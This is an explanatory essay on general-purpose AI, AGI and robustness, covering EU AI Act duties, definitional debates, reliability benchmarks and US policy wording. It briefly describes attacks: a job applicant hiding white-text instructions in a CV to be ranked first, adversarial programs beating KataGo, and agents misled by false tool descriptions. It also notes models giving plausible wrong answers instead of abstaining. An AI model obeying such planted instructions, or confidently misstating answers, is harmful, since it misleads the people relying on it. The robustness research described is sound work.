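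If a model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The evaluation must include testing with adversarial inputs. Nolte and colleagues note that these models have no general robustness requirement like the one in Article 15. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for developers of the riskiest models to make their safety measures robust to attack. This covers measures such as a chatbot's refusal to help build a weapon, but doesn't require the chatbot to answer history questions equally well however a user words them.

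A model can therefore be legally general-purpose while performing unsteadily, as GPT-3 did. A high-risk system must be robust even if it does only one thing.

### One model, from release to a hiring decision

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It can translate, write code and summarise documents, so it is general-purpose, but its training compute is below the threshold for systemic risk. A software company pays to use it in two products, an app that suggests recipes and a program that ranks job applicants. A bank buys the ranking program.

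The recipe app isn't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it. The ranking program is high-risk because Annex III includes systems for analysing job applications and evaluating candidates. Both products use the same model, but for different intended purposes. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the intended purpose as the main test for Annex III.

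| | Legal role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, information for the software company, copyright policy, training-data summary | 2 August 2025 |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others | 2 December 2027 |
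| Bank | Deployer (user) of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, supervising the system, telling applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

If the developer itself sold the ranking program, it would have both sets of provider duties. The bank could also become the legal provider of a high-risk system if its recruiters ranked applicants with a general chatbot whose provider hadn't intended it for high-risk uses.

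Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this kind of arrangement with developers and compliance staff from an Italian bank. The program they describe works in five stages. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and draws up a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision.

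Robustness could fail at several of these stages. The program might miss an applicant's last job because the CV has two columns, and then give the applicant a low score. The software company could test for this by submitting the same CV in ten layouts and comparing the scores. An applicant could also use white text on a white background to hide an instruction to rank them first. This would be a deliberate attack, so it falls under cybersecurity on Nolte and colleagues' reading.

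The software company is responsible for the finished program, but Punzi and colleagues warn that it may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that the program complies. The company can run the layout test without the developer's help, but it will find it much harder to learn whether the model's training data contained enough CVs from older applicants, or whether the developer changed the model last week. The bank then has less information for supervising the program, and a rejected applicant may get a worse explanation.

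The Act tries to reduce this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on information and technical access. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added fines for breaking this rule.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the software company starts selling its program before 2 December 2027, Article 15 will apply only if the company significantly changes the program's design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank could therefore still be using an older ranking program in 2031 that never had to meet the robustness requirement.

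### How general-purpose AI gets mistaken for AGI

In *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, the blogger joiningdots argues that people confuse general-purpose AI with AGI because both get shortened to "general". The post traces "general-purpose" to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 used "general purpose technologies" for inventions that spread through many industries, such as electricity. A technology can be general-purpose in this sense without being intelligent, whereas AGI, on this account, concerns whether a machine can learn and understand as people do.

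joiningdots illustrates the mistake with language models that couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". People shared these failures as proof that AI wasn't really intelligent. The failures were reasonable evidence against AGI, at least under definitions that require a system to match people across ordinary mental tasks. They had little bearing on whether the models were general-purpose, since a model can translate contracts and summarise reports without being able to count letters.

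The post's other claim, that the AI Act uses the economists' idea, is only partly right. A model that performs many tasks well could meet the Act's definition on its first day on sale, before any industry had adopted it. Because the Act's definition is about what a model can do, it is closer to AGI than the economists' idea, which also covers electricity. But a model can meet the definition without meeting any of the standards for AGI, whether human-level performance, efficient learning or economic value.

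French has separate terms for general-purpose AI and AGI. The Act's French text refers to AI "à usage général" (for general use), while AGI is "intelligence artificielle générale". In Chinese, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*) can mean either. The first two characters, 通用, can mean "general", "universal" or "in general use", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use the term for AGI, but translators into Chinese also use it for the AI Act's "general-purpose AI". Translators into English render it both ways.

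On 28 April 2023, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for the country to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", in which case China's leaders seem to be setting out to match the human mind, or as "general-purpose AI", in which case they may be encouraging companies to build and use systems like ChatGPT, released five months earlier. The sentence is too short to tell which they meant.

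In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, a term that can be translated as "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). One heading gives large models as an example of this technology, and the measures call for its use in areas such as government services, medicine and finance. "General-purpose AI" fits these passages well, because large models already existed and the city wanted people to use them. But another passage calls for research into new paths to 通用人工智能, including brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI that acts through a physical body. "AGI" seems more natural there, because the passage describes something researchers are still trying to reach.

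A translator who uses one English term throughout will probably mislead readers somewhere in the document, but varying the term hides the fact that the city used the same words each time. The safest solution is to print the Chinese term beside the English one and explain that it has both meanings.

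## Does general ability bring robustness, or require it?

EU law treats generality and robustness separately, but the two could still occur together in practice. If broad ability always brought robustness, a company that had demonstrated broad ability could reasonably claim robustness too, and confusing the words would do little harm. Researchers disagree about how the two properties are related. François Chollet puts them on a single scale, Gary Marcus includes both in one definition, and others treat them as independent.

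### A single scale

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts systems by how far they can go beyond the situations that they or their developers have already met:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | Nothing new, because its makers know every case in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
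| Local generalisation, or "robustness" | New cases of familiar tasks | A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad generalisation, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations within a broad category of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks across many domains | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

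He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people can face.

It makes sense to put robustness and generality on a single scale because the line between a changed condition and a new task is partly a matter of choice. Suppose a program can read digits on scanned forms and on dark street signs. We could call this one task and say the program is robust to a change in lighting, or call it two tasks and say the program is slightly more general. If we keep adding conditions that the program must handle, we will eventually have described a broad system.

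But Chollet uses "robustness" in an unusual sense. It requires good performance on new cases "from a known distribution", which most researchers call generalisation. The noughts-and-crosses program plays perfectly every time, yet it ranks below "robustness" because none of the positions it faces are new. A cat-and-dog classifier could qualify and still fail on photographs from a different camera.

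GPT-3 shows that a system can be broad without being robust. It attempted many kinds of task, but reordering four examples in its prompt could change its accuracy drastically. This doesn't refute Chollet's scale, because he distinguishes doing many tasks from handling new ones. He warned that a test with more tasks still measures only skill if developers know the tasks in advance.

People are harder to fit on the scale if each step is supposed to include the ones below. An accountant could learn almost any office job, which puts her at the top, but when she is tired she will mistype a figure that a calculator would get right. A system's place on the scale describes how much novelty it can handle, not how often it fails at things it can already do.

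### Two properties in one definition

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) defines "robust artificial intelligence" as intelligence that people can count on to "apply what it knows to a wide range of problems" systematically and reliably, and to carry over what it learns from one context to another, as an ordinary adult does. Marcus considers this a more modest goal than AGI.

He contrasts it with narrow and "pointillistic" intelligence. Narrow intelligence does one thing extremely well, such as playing a board game, but may fail if the board is a different size. Pointillistic intelligence works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. For example, one image classifier recognised school buses but not a bus lying on its side on a snowy road. The language model GPT-2 was given a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and it gave the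 new number of frogs as seventeen.

Under Marcus's definition, a pocket calculator isn't robust AI because it is too narrow, and GPT-3 isn't because it is too unreliable. These examples don't refute the definition, but they show that "not robust" can describe two different failings. Suppose a hospital manager hears that the ward's dose calculator "is not robust AI". By Marcus's definition, this could be true just because the calculator can only calculate doses. In the usual sense of "robust", it would be a reason to stop using the calculator immediately.

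The combined definition does suit Marcus's purpose, which is to describe AI that people could trust in homes, in hospitals and on roads. A household robot, for example, needs to be both broad and dependable. He also makes the separate, testable claim that systems will keep failing unpredictably unless they reason with detailed internal models of the world. If he is right, training on more data might keep making systems broader without ever making them dependable.

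### What "independent" could mean

Rabanser and colleagues take the third position. They describe what they call reliability, which includes consistency and robustness, as independent of raw capability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits.

This could mean only that each property can exist without the other, as the calculator and GPT-3 show. It could also mean that knowing about one gives no information about the other, which two examples can't establish. Some tall people weigh less than some short people, but tall people are heavier on average. Similarly, more capable systems could be more robust on average despite many exceptions.

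In the case of consistency, the second meaning can't be entirely right. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a system with perfect accuracy is automatically consistent, because it always succeeds. They accept this but reply that current systems are far from perfect. Their own formula shows how quickly the connection weakens. If a system's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency must lie between

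(2*a* − 1)² and 1.

For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when the system has the same chance of success at every task, and highest when it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others. At 99% accuracy, consistency is at least 0.96. At 90% it can be as low as 0.64, and at 60% it can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

A system that gets everything right in normal conditions could still get everything wrong when conditions change, so its performance in normal conditions doesn't guarantee any minimum level of robustness. Only a test in changed conditions can rule out such a failure.

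### Can a small change in the tasks undo generality?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that generality itself is fragile. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and its circumstances, so anyone who calls a system AGI must specify which tasks count, how often each one comes up (the task distribution), how to score performance, and what resources the system may use.

He then lists nine requirements. One is robustness, so on his definition AGI requires robustness automatically. Another is breadth:

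P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the distribution, θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. If δ is 5%, the system must pass at least 95% of tasks, counting common tasks more heavily than rare ones.

Majumdar proves that a system can be AGI for one task distribution and not for another. His proof compares two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. Nobody would call a system general for doing one task, but the conclusion also holds for more ordinary distributions. A system that can do all desk work but no physical work would meet the breadth requirement if desk work made up 98% of the tasks, but fail it at 80%.

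His next result is about small changes. Imagine an office assistant that passes every task it currently receives. It can't read handwritten delivery notes, but nobody sends it any. Then the company expands into deliveries, and the notes become 6% of its work. The assistant now passes only 94% of its tasks, so it no longer meets the breadth requirement, although the assistant itself hasn't changed. In general, the new distribution is

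(1 − η) × the old distribution + η × a task the system fails,

where η (eta) is the share of work that moves to the failed task. Whenever η is greater than δ, the system fails the requirement.

Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, which is more than he proves. If the delivery notes made up 4% of the work, the assistant would still pass 96% of its tasks, which is above the 95% limit. A tiny change is enough only if the system is already close to that limit. For example, a system that passes 95.5% of its tasks drops below 95% when 0.6% of its work moves to a task it fails.

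The proof about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar states that a robustness guarantee fails if a change in conditions makes performance unacceptably worse on any share of tasks, however small. This follows only if the guarantee allows no failures. A guarantee that allows failure on 5% of tasks still holds if the change causes failure on only 2%.

Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI, so AI systems can't certify themselves. He relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any program that correctly answers such questions about the behaviour of every program. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have limited resources. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the system on each one. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure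 that is right about every system, and people can still gather good evidence about a particular one.

The framework remains useful despite these problems. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness needs a stated range of conditions, and Majumdar shows that a claim of generality needs a stated range of tasks. For example, a company that advertises an assistant that can do "95% of office tasks" should specify which offices those tasks come from.

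High performance across a wide range of real tasks requires robustness to the variation those tasks normally contain. For example, customers word the same request in many ways, so a system that correctly handles 95% of real requests must cope with most of those wordings. High performance doesn't require robustness to unusual conditions or deliberate attacks, and a system that attempts many tasks but often fails may have little robustness of any kind.

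### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

If high performance were enough to make a system robust to attack, the best Go programs should be robust. They play far better than any human, their opponents can only place stones or pass, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of these programs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move.

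KataGo beats professionals but loses to the exploiting program, which was bad at Go and lost to a human amateur. Human experts also learned the exploiting program's strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One of its standards was that a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make.

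KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after further training that took only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The final defender beat earlier attackers in almost every game, but the last attacker won 90% of games against it, and still won 42% when the defender used 65,536 steps of search per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81%. The researchers' third defence was a Go program with a different type of neural network, which lost to the same kind of attack.

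More search made attacks less successful, so extra computing power added some robustness. Unlike an ordinary opponent, the attackers could consult a copy of the defender's network as often as they liked while the defender stayed the same.

These results are strong evidence that superhuman performance doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. They are weaker evidence about generality, because KataGo plays only one game. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices how to defend against the attack. General learning ability may help a player recover from a weakness quickly, even if it doesn't prevent the weakness.

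### Larger language models

Language models are better evidence about generality because they handle many kinds of task. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models of different sizes in several families, including models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

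Questions that were easy for people were usually easy for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, users could not rely on the larger, more heavily trained models to avoid errors. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, said these models performed better on difficult tasks but were less reliable on simple ones. The models tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question.

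A student gets the same mark for leaving a question blank as for confidently writing something false, but the blank is better for anyone who wants to use the answers because it shows which question needs checking. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert says human supervision doesn't solve the problem because people trust the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

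"Less reliable" in the study's title therefore refers to more than how consistently a model succeeds. The study also found that larger models were steadier when people reworded a question, although some instability remained. Scale improved this kind of robustness but made errors harder to notice.

The models in the *Nature* study are now old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They answered 165 questions from GAIA, which tests skills such as browsing the web and handling files. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

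Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

Robustness generally improved with model size. Most models handled failing tools and unfamiliar formats well, and many scored close to the maximum. Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, while an agent searching the web can respond to a misreading by taking entirely different steps.

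If this explanation is right, robustness is harder to achieve in the open-ended work that people most want general systems to do. A company could test its agent's robustness on airline bookings, find almost no problems, and wrongly conclude that the agent would be as robust when doing research.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, the opposite of the pattern for robustness. A larger model may be able to solve a problem in several ways and use a different one each time. This variety is useful for brainstorming but not for deciding whether to give refunds.

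Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. That score combines robustness with consistency and with how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The smaller gains in reliability partly reflect the limits of the test, because agents that already cope with nearly every simulated fault can't improve much. The researchers also used only one agent design per benchmark and, where possible, a setting that reduces randomness, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

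### Ninety per cent, eight times

High accuracy can hide a lot of inconsistency when people use a system repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of handling a refund correctly, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it handles eight identical requests correctly is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

More often than not, at least one of the eight customers would get the wrong decision. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight right, the agent would need to succeed in about 98.7% of runs.

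Now suppose another agent always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the other 10%. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it gets all eight runs right on 90% of tasks. Its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person. With the first agent, the owner doesn't know which customers it will fail.

How a company counts success matters just as much. The first agent scores almost 100% if a task counts as solved when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but only 43% if all eight must succeed. The lenient count is reasonable for a programmer who can test eight pieces of code and keep one that works, but not for an agent that makes payments nobody checks.

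### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a smooth decline in success as tasks get longer. We can write it as

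odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^*k*,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* sets how steeply success declines.

At the 80% horizon, the odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so (289 ÷ 27)^*k* = 4, which gives *k* ≈ 0.585. For a two-hour task, the odds are then

(289 ÷ 120)^0.585 ≈ 1.67,

and the chance of success is 1.67 ÷ 2.67, or about 63%. Someone who hears that a model has a horizon of nearly five hours might expect it to be dependable on two-hour tasks, but by this estimate it would fail more than a third of them.

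Horizons have grown since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

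The curve describes success across different tasks rather than consistency on each one. A 63% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes 63% of them and never completes the rest. It could also mean that the model has a 63% chance at each task, in which case it would complete the same task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. A time horizon also doesn't measure what happens when someone rewords the instructions or a document contains a mistake, so a longer horizon isn't by itself evidence of greater robustness.

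### Agents with missing or false information

In October 2026, Xu, Han and colleagues tested this kind of robustness directly in *AgentPerturb*. They gave ten recent models 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work with several software tools. Each task also had 12 altered versions. The researchers changed the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools, and they changed each in three ways: by removing information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error.

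Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The table gives scores for five of the models and the average for all ten, with the relative loss in brackets:

| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Toolathlon: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
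| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score of the ten models on the original APEX-Agents tasks but lost almost half of it, while Kimi-K3 had the worst score and lost almost nothing. V4-Pro would be a much better choice than V4-Flash for a company whose documents were out of date, but a buyer who looked only at the original scores would choose V4-Flash.

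Xu and colleagues also compared robustness with each model's score on a general index of ability. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. This is some evidence that more capable models tend to be more robust, but the overall relationship was weak, and with only ten models it could easily be due to chance. The two DeepSeek models were one point apart on the index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

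The individual figures are also uncertain. There are 25 original tasks, so one more success on them raises a model's score by four points. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes one of the ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped create the altered tasks, which may have made them easier for it. Every model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which may have suited GPT-5.6 Sol.

Which changes did the most harm depended on the kind of work. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm. On APEX-Agents, several changes were similarly harmful, especially those to the written procedures. When information was missing, the agent had to ask for it, so the versions with missing information tested both whether it noticed the gap and how steadily it worked.

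The researchers examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed version of a task after completing the original. It rarely questioned the altered information and often passed errors on without checking them. In tests of another model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A missing tool produces an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no warning. A person might make the same mistake with a mislabelled button, but would probably become suspicious after a few strange results.

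Newer models seem to resist some false information better. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested five recent models with material that was half contaminated. The material misled them 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for an earlier group of models. But resisting false content and resisting traps that waste an agent's steps remained separate abilities, and predicting one from the other succeeded at a rate close to chance. An agent that rejects a forged document may still move repeatedly between the same three web pages, so its developers need to test for both.

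## What has confusing these terms done to policy, law and contracts?

Some official texts and contracts have treated breadth, human-level ability and consciousness as one property, although they are separate. Their wording is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that anyone made a worse decision because of it.

### "Weak" and "strong" AI in a US memorandum

In January 2020, the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, drafted advice for agencies on regulating AI outside government. Its acting director, Russell Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, focused the draft on "narrow" or "weak" AI, which performs "domain-specific or specialized tasks". He put "strong" or "general" AI beyond its scope, and described it as AI that meets any of these conditions:

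- It may be sentient or conscious.
- It can work across a wide variety of domains and performs at least as well as a human.
- It can improve its own general cognitive abilities to about the human level or beyond.

The draft therefore used the same label for a claim about minds and a claim about ability. Because "or" joins the conditions, a system that met either one would have been out of scope.

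Vought signed the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020. It kept the draft's sentence about narrow AI but dropped the one excluding strong AI, and Vought gave no reason for the change. Citing M-21-06 as excluding strong AI is therefore a mistake, because only the draft excludes it.

A language model might attempt many kinds of task but do a lot of them badly, without being conscious or able to improve itself. It wouldn't have been "strong" under the draft, because breadth counted only alongside human-level performance. It wouldn't fit the description of "weak" AI either, because its tasks aren't specialised. OpenAI introduced a model much like this, GPT-3, in May 2020, between the draft and the final version.

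Both versions also use a definition of AI that Congress passed in 2018. It has five alternatives, one of which covers any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. GPT-3 fits that easily. The table shows where different systems would fall:

| System | January draft | Final memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only ranks job applications | In focus | In focus |
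| The same program, if it might be conscious | In focus, but also excluded | In focus |
| Broad language model below human level | Neither in focus nor excluded | Within the definition of AI, but not in focus |
| Broad system at human level | Excluded | Within the definition of AI, but not in focus |

The possibly conscious program is a far-fetched example, but it shows the trouble with mixing the two senses of "strong". Officials would have needed a view on machine consciousness before they could decide whether the draft applied to a piece of hiring software. The final memorandum avoids this problem. It still doesn't clearly cover broad language models, but "focuses on" is weaker than "applies only to", so an agency could reasonably have applied the advice to them.

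A system excluded from the draft could still have been regulated, and perhaps more easily. Vought's main message was that agencies should avoid actions that "needlessly hamper" innovation and not hold AI to an "impossibly high standard". Since the draft's warnings didn't cover strong AI, an agency could have argued that it was freer to restrict a human-level system than a narrow one such as a spam filter. Another agency might have ignored strong AI altogether, because the draft called its applications "more theoretical".

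The wording of the final memorandum doesn't show whether any agency did either of these things. The memorandum required agencies with relevant powers to submit plans by 17 May 2021, listing their legal authority over AI and any regulations they were considering. If an agency had left language models out of its plan because they weren't "narrow", that would be a documented effect of the wording. Without such a case, any harm from the gap in the text is an inference.

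The final memorandum also uses "robust" in two senses. Vought writes that American policy has produced a "robust innovation ecosystem", meaning a thriving one, and that agencies should promote "reliable, robust, and trustworthy AI applications". He doesn't specify which properties of an application should hold up, or against what, so two agencies could follow this advice and run completely different tests.

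### Human comparisons in definitions of AI

Other parts of the 2018 definition compare machines with people. One alternative covers systems "designed to think or act like a human", and another covers tasks that require "human-like perception, cognition, planning" or similar abilities.

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about how to define AI and reviewed published policy documents. The researchers they surveyed favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers tended to compare systems with human thinking and behaviour.

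This difference can determine which systems a law covers. Suppose a city orders an audit of all AI in its welfare office, which uses a program to score claimants' risk of fraud. If "AI" means software that makes predictions from data, the audit covers the program. If it means software that thinks like a person, the office could argue that its program only adds up points and is therefore exempt.

Krafft and colleagues warn that human-based definitions fit hypothetical future machines better than the technology already in use, so regulators may worry about the future and neglect existing problems. The survey and the documents are good evidence that the definitions differed, but they don't establish that regulators neglected existing problems. Showing that would require comparing what regulators did under each kind of definition.

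The study also predates ChatGPT. Because millions of people now talk to chatbots, a definition based on human-like behaviour covers more of the systems in use than it did then. But it covers the fraud program no better than before, so the warning still applies to much of the less visible software that makes decisions about people.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits.

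The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" uses what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls "an existing term of art". Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, but the order applies the name to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* quotes that law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes a spam filter, which decides which emails to hide, and a program that predicts how many sandwiches a canteen will sell.

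The order thus uses a word for an extreme level of performance to name a category that requires no particular level. Its justification concerns only the most advanced systems. The first section of the full text, which the Hindustan Times published in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises what "today's frontier systems" can do, but the definition in the third section isn't limited to them. Even if the name suited GPT-6 Astra, that wouldn't justify applying it to a spam filter.

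Trump's own explanation confuses a different pair of properties. On the day he signed the order, he said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. "Artificial" describes where something comes from and "powerful" describes what it can do, so something can be both.

### What agencies and companies have had to do

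US officials have adopted the new term. The standards agency NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use it. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, held a roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence", as reported in *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (Newsroom America, 2026).

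The legal effect has been much smaller. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advises that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. Trump went further on 8 October by posting that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't name a penalty either.

Companies that work with the government still have some extra checking to do, because agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants, and both terms will be in use for years. For example, a contractor's 2025 contract might require it to report any use of "artificial intelligence", and in November 2026 the same agency might send it a questionnaire about "super intelligence". Under the order's definition, both cover the same software. A manager who knows only the research meaning of "super intelligence" might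 answer that the company has none, and leave out a chatbot that the contract requires it to report.

This mistake is hypothetical, but lawyers are already advising clients on how to avoid similar ones. Mondaq suggests asking agencies to confirm that requirements haven't changed. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies, so Arnold & Porter recommend that companies check their wording in proposals and filings. Companies may still want to use the original term when citing an existing law or contract.

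### A new legal definition

The order could have larger consequences if Congress changes the definition itself. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The definition has to reflect the capabilities praised in the order's first section, and Kratsios must also assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI.

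A definition that reflected those capabilities would probably be narrower than the current one. If it applied only to frontier systems and Congress replaced the current definition with it everywhere, laws about "artificial intelligence" might stop covering simpler programs, such as the one that scores welfare claimants. If Congress kept the current definition and added the new one, those laws could stay as they are. If Congress only renamed the current definition, the laws would cover the same programs as before, but the new name would be as misleading as it is in the order.

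Federal contracts, grant programmes and reporting rules often borrow the current definition, as Mondaq notes, so changing it could affect far more than the statutes Congress amends. State laws might keep the old term and meaning. The same product could then be "AI" under state law but not "SI" under federal law.

Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether Kratsios's proposal will be public. If no definition is published, he may still have met the deadline by sending the proposal only to the President.

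### Would the SEC make the term compulsory?

On the day the proposal was due, Trump criticised a Fox News host for saying "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes the post, in which he wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "super intelligence". Trump explained that Atkins, like him, "likes ACCURACY in language!"

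The SEC has several ways to pressure listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Its staff could issue guidance or question companies that use other words in their filings. It also has the authority to define terms, and could tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of its cost to companies. Companies could challenge the rule in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts.

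Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. Trump's "soon" implies that there was no requirement yet, and neither newspaper reported a rule or a new definition.

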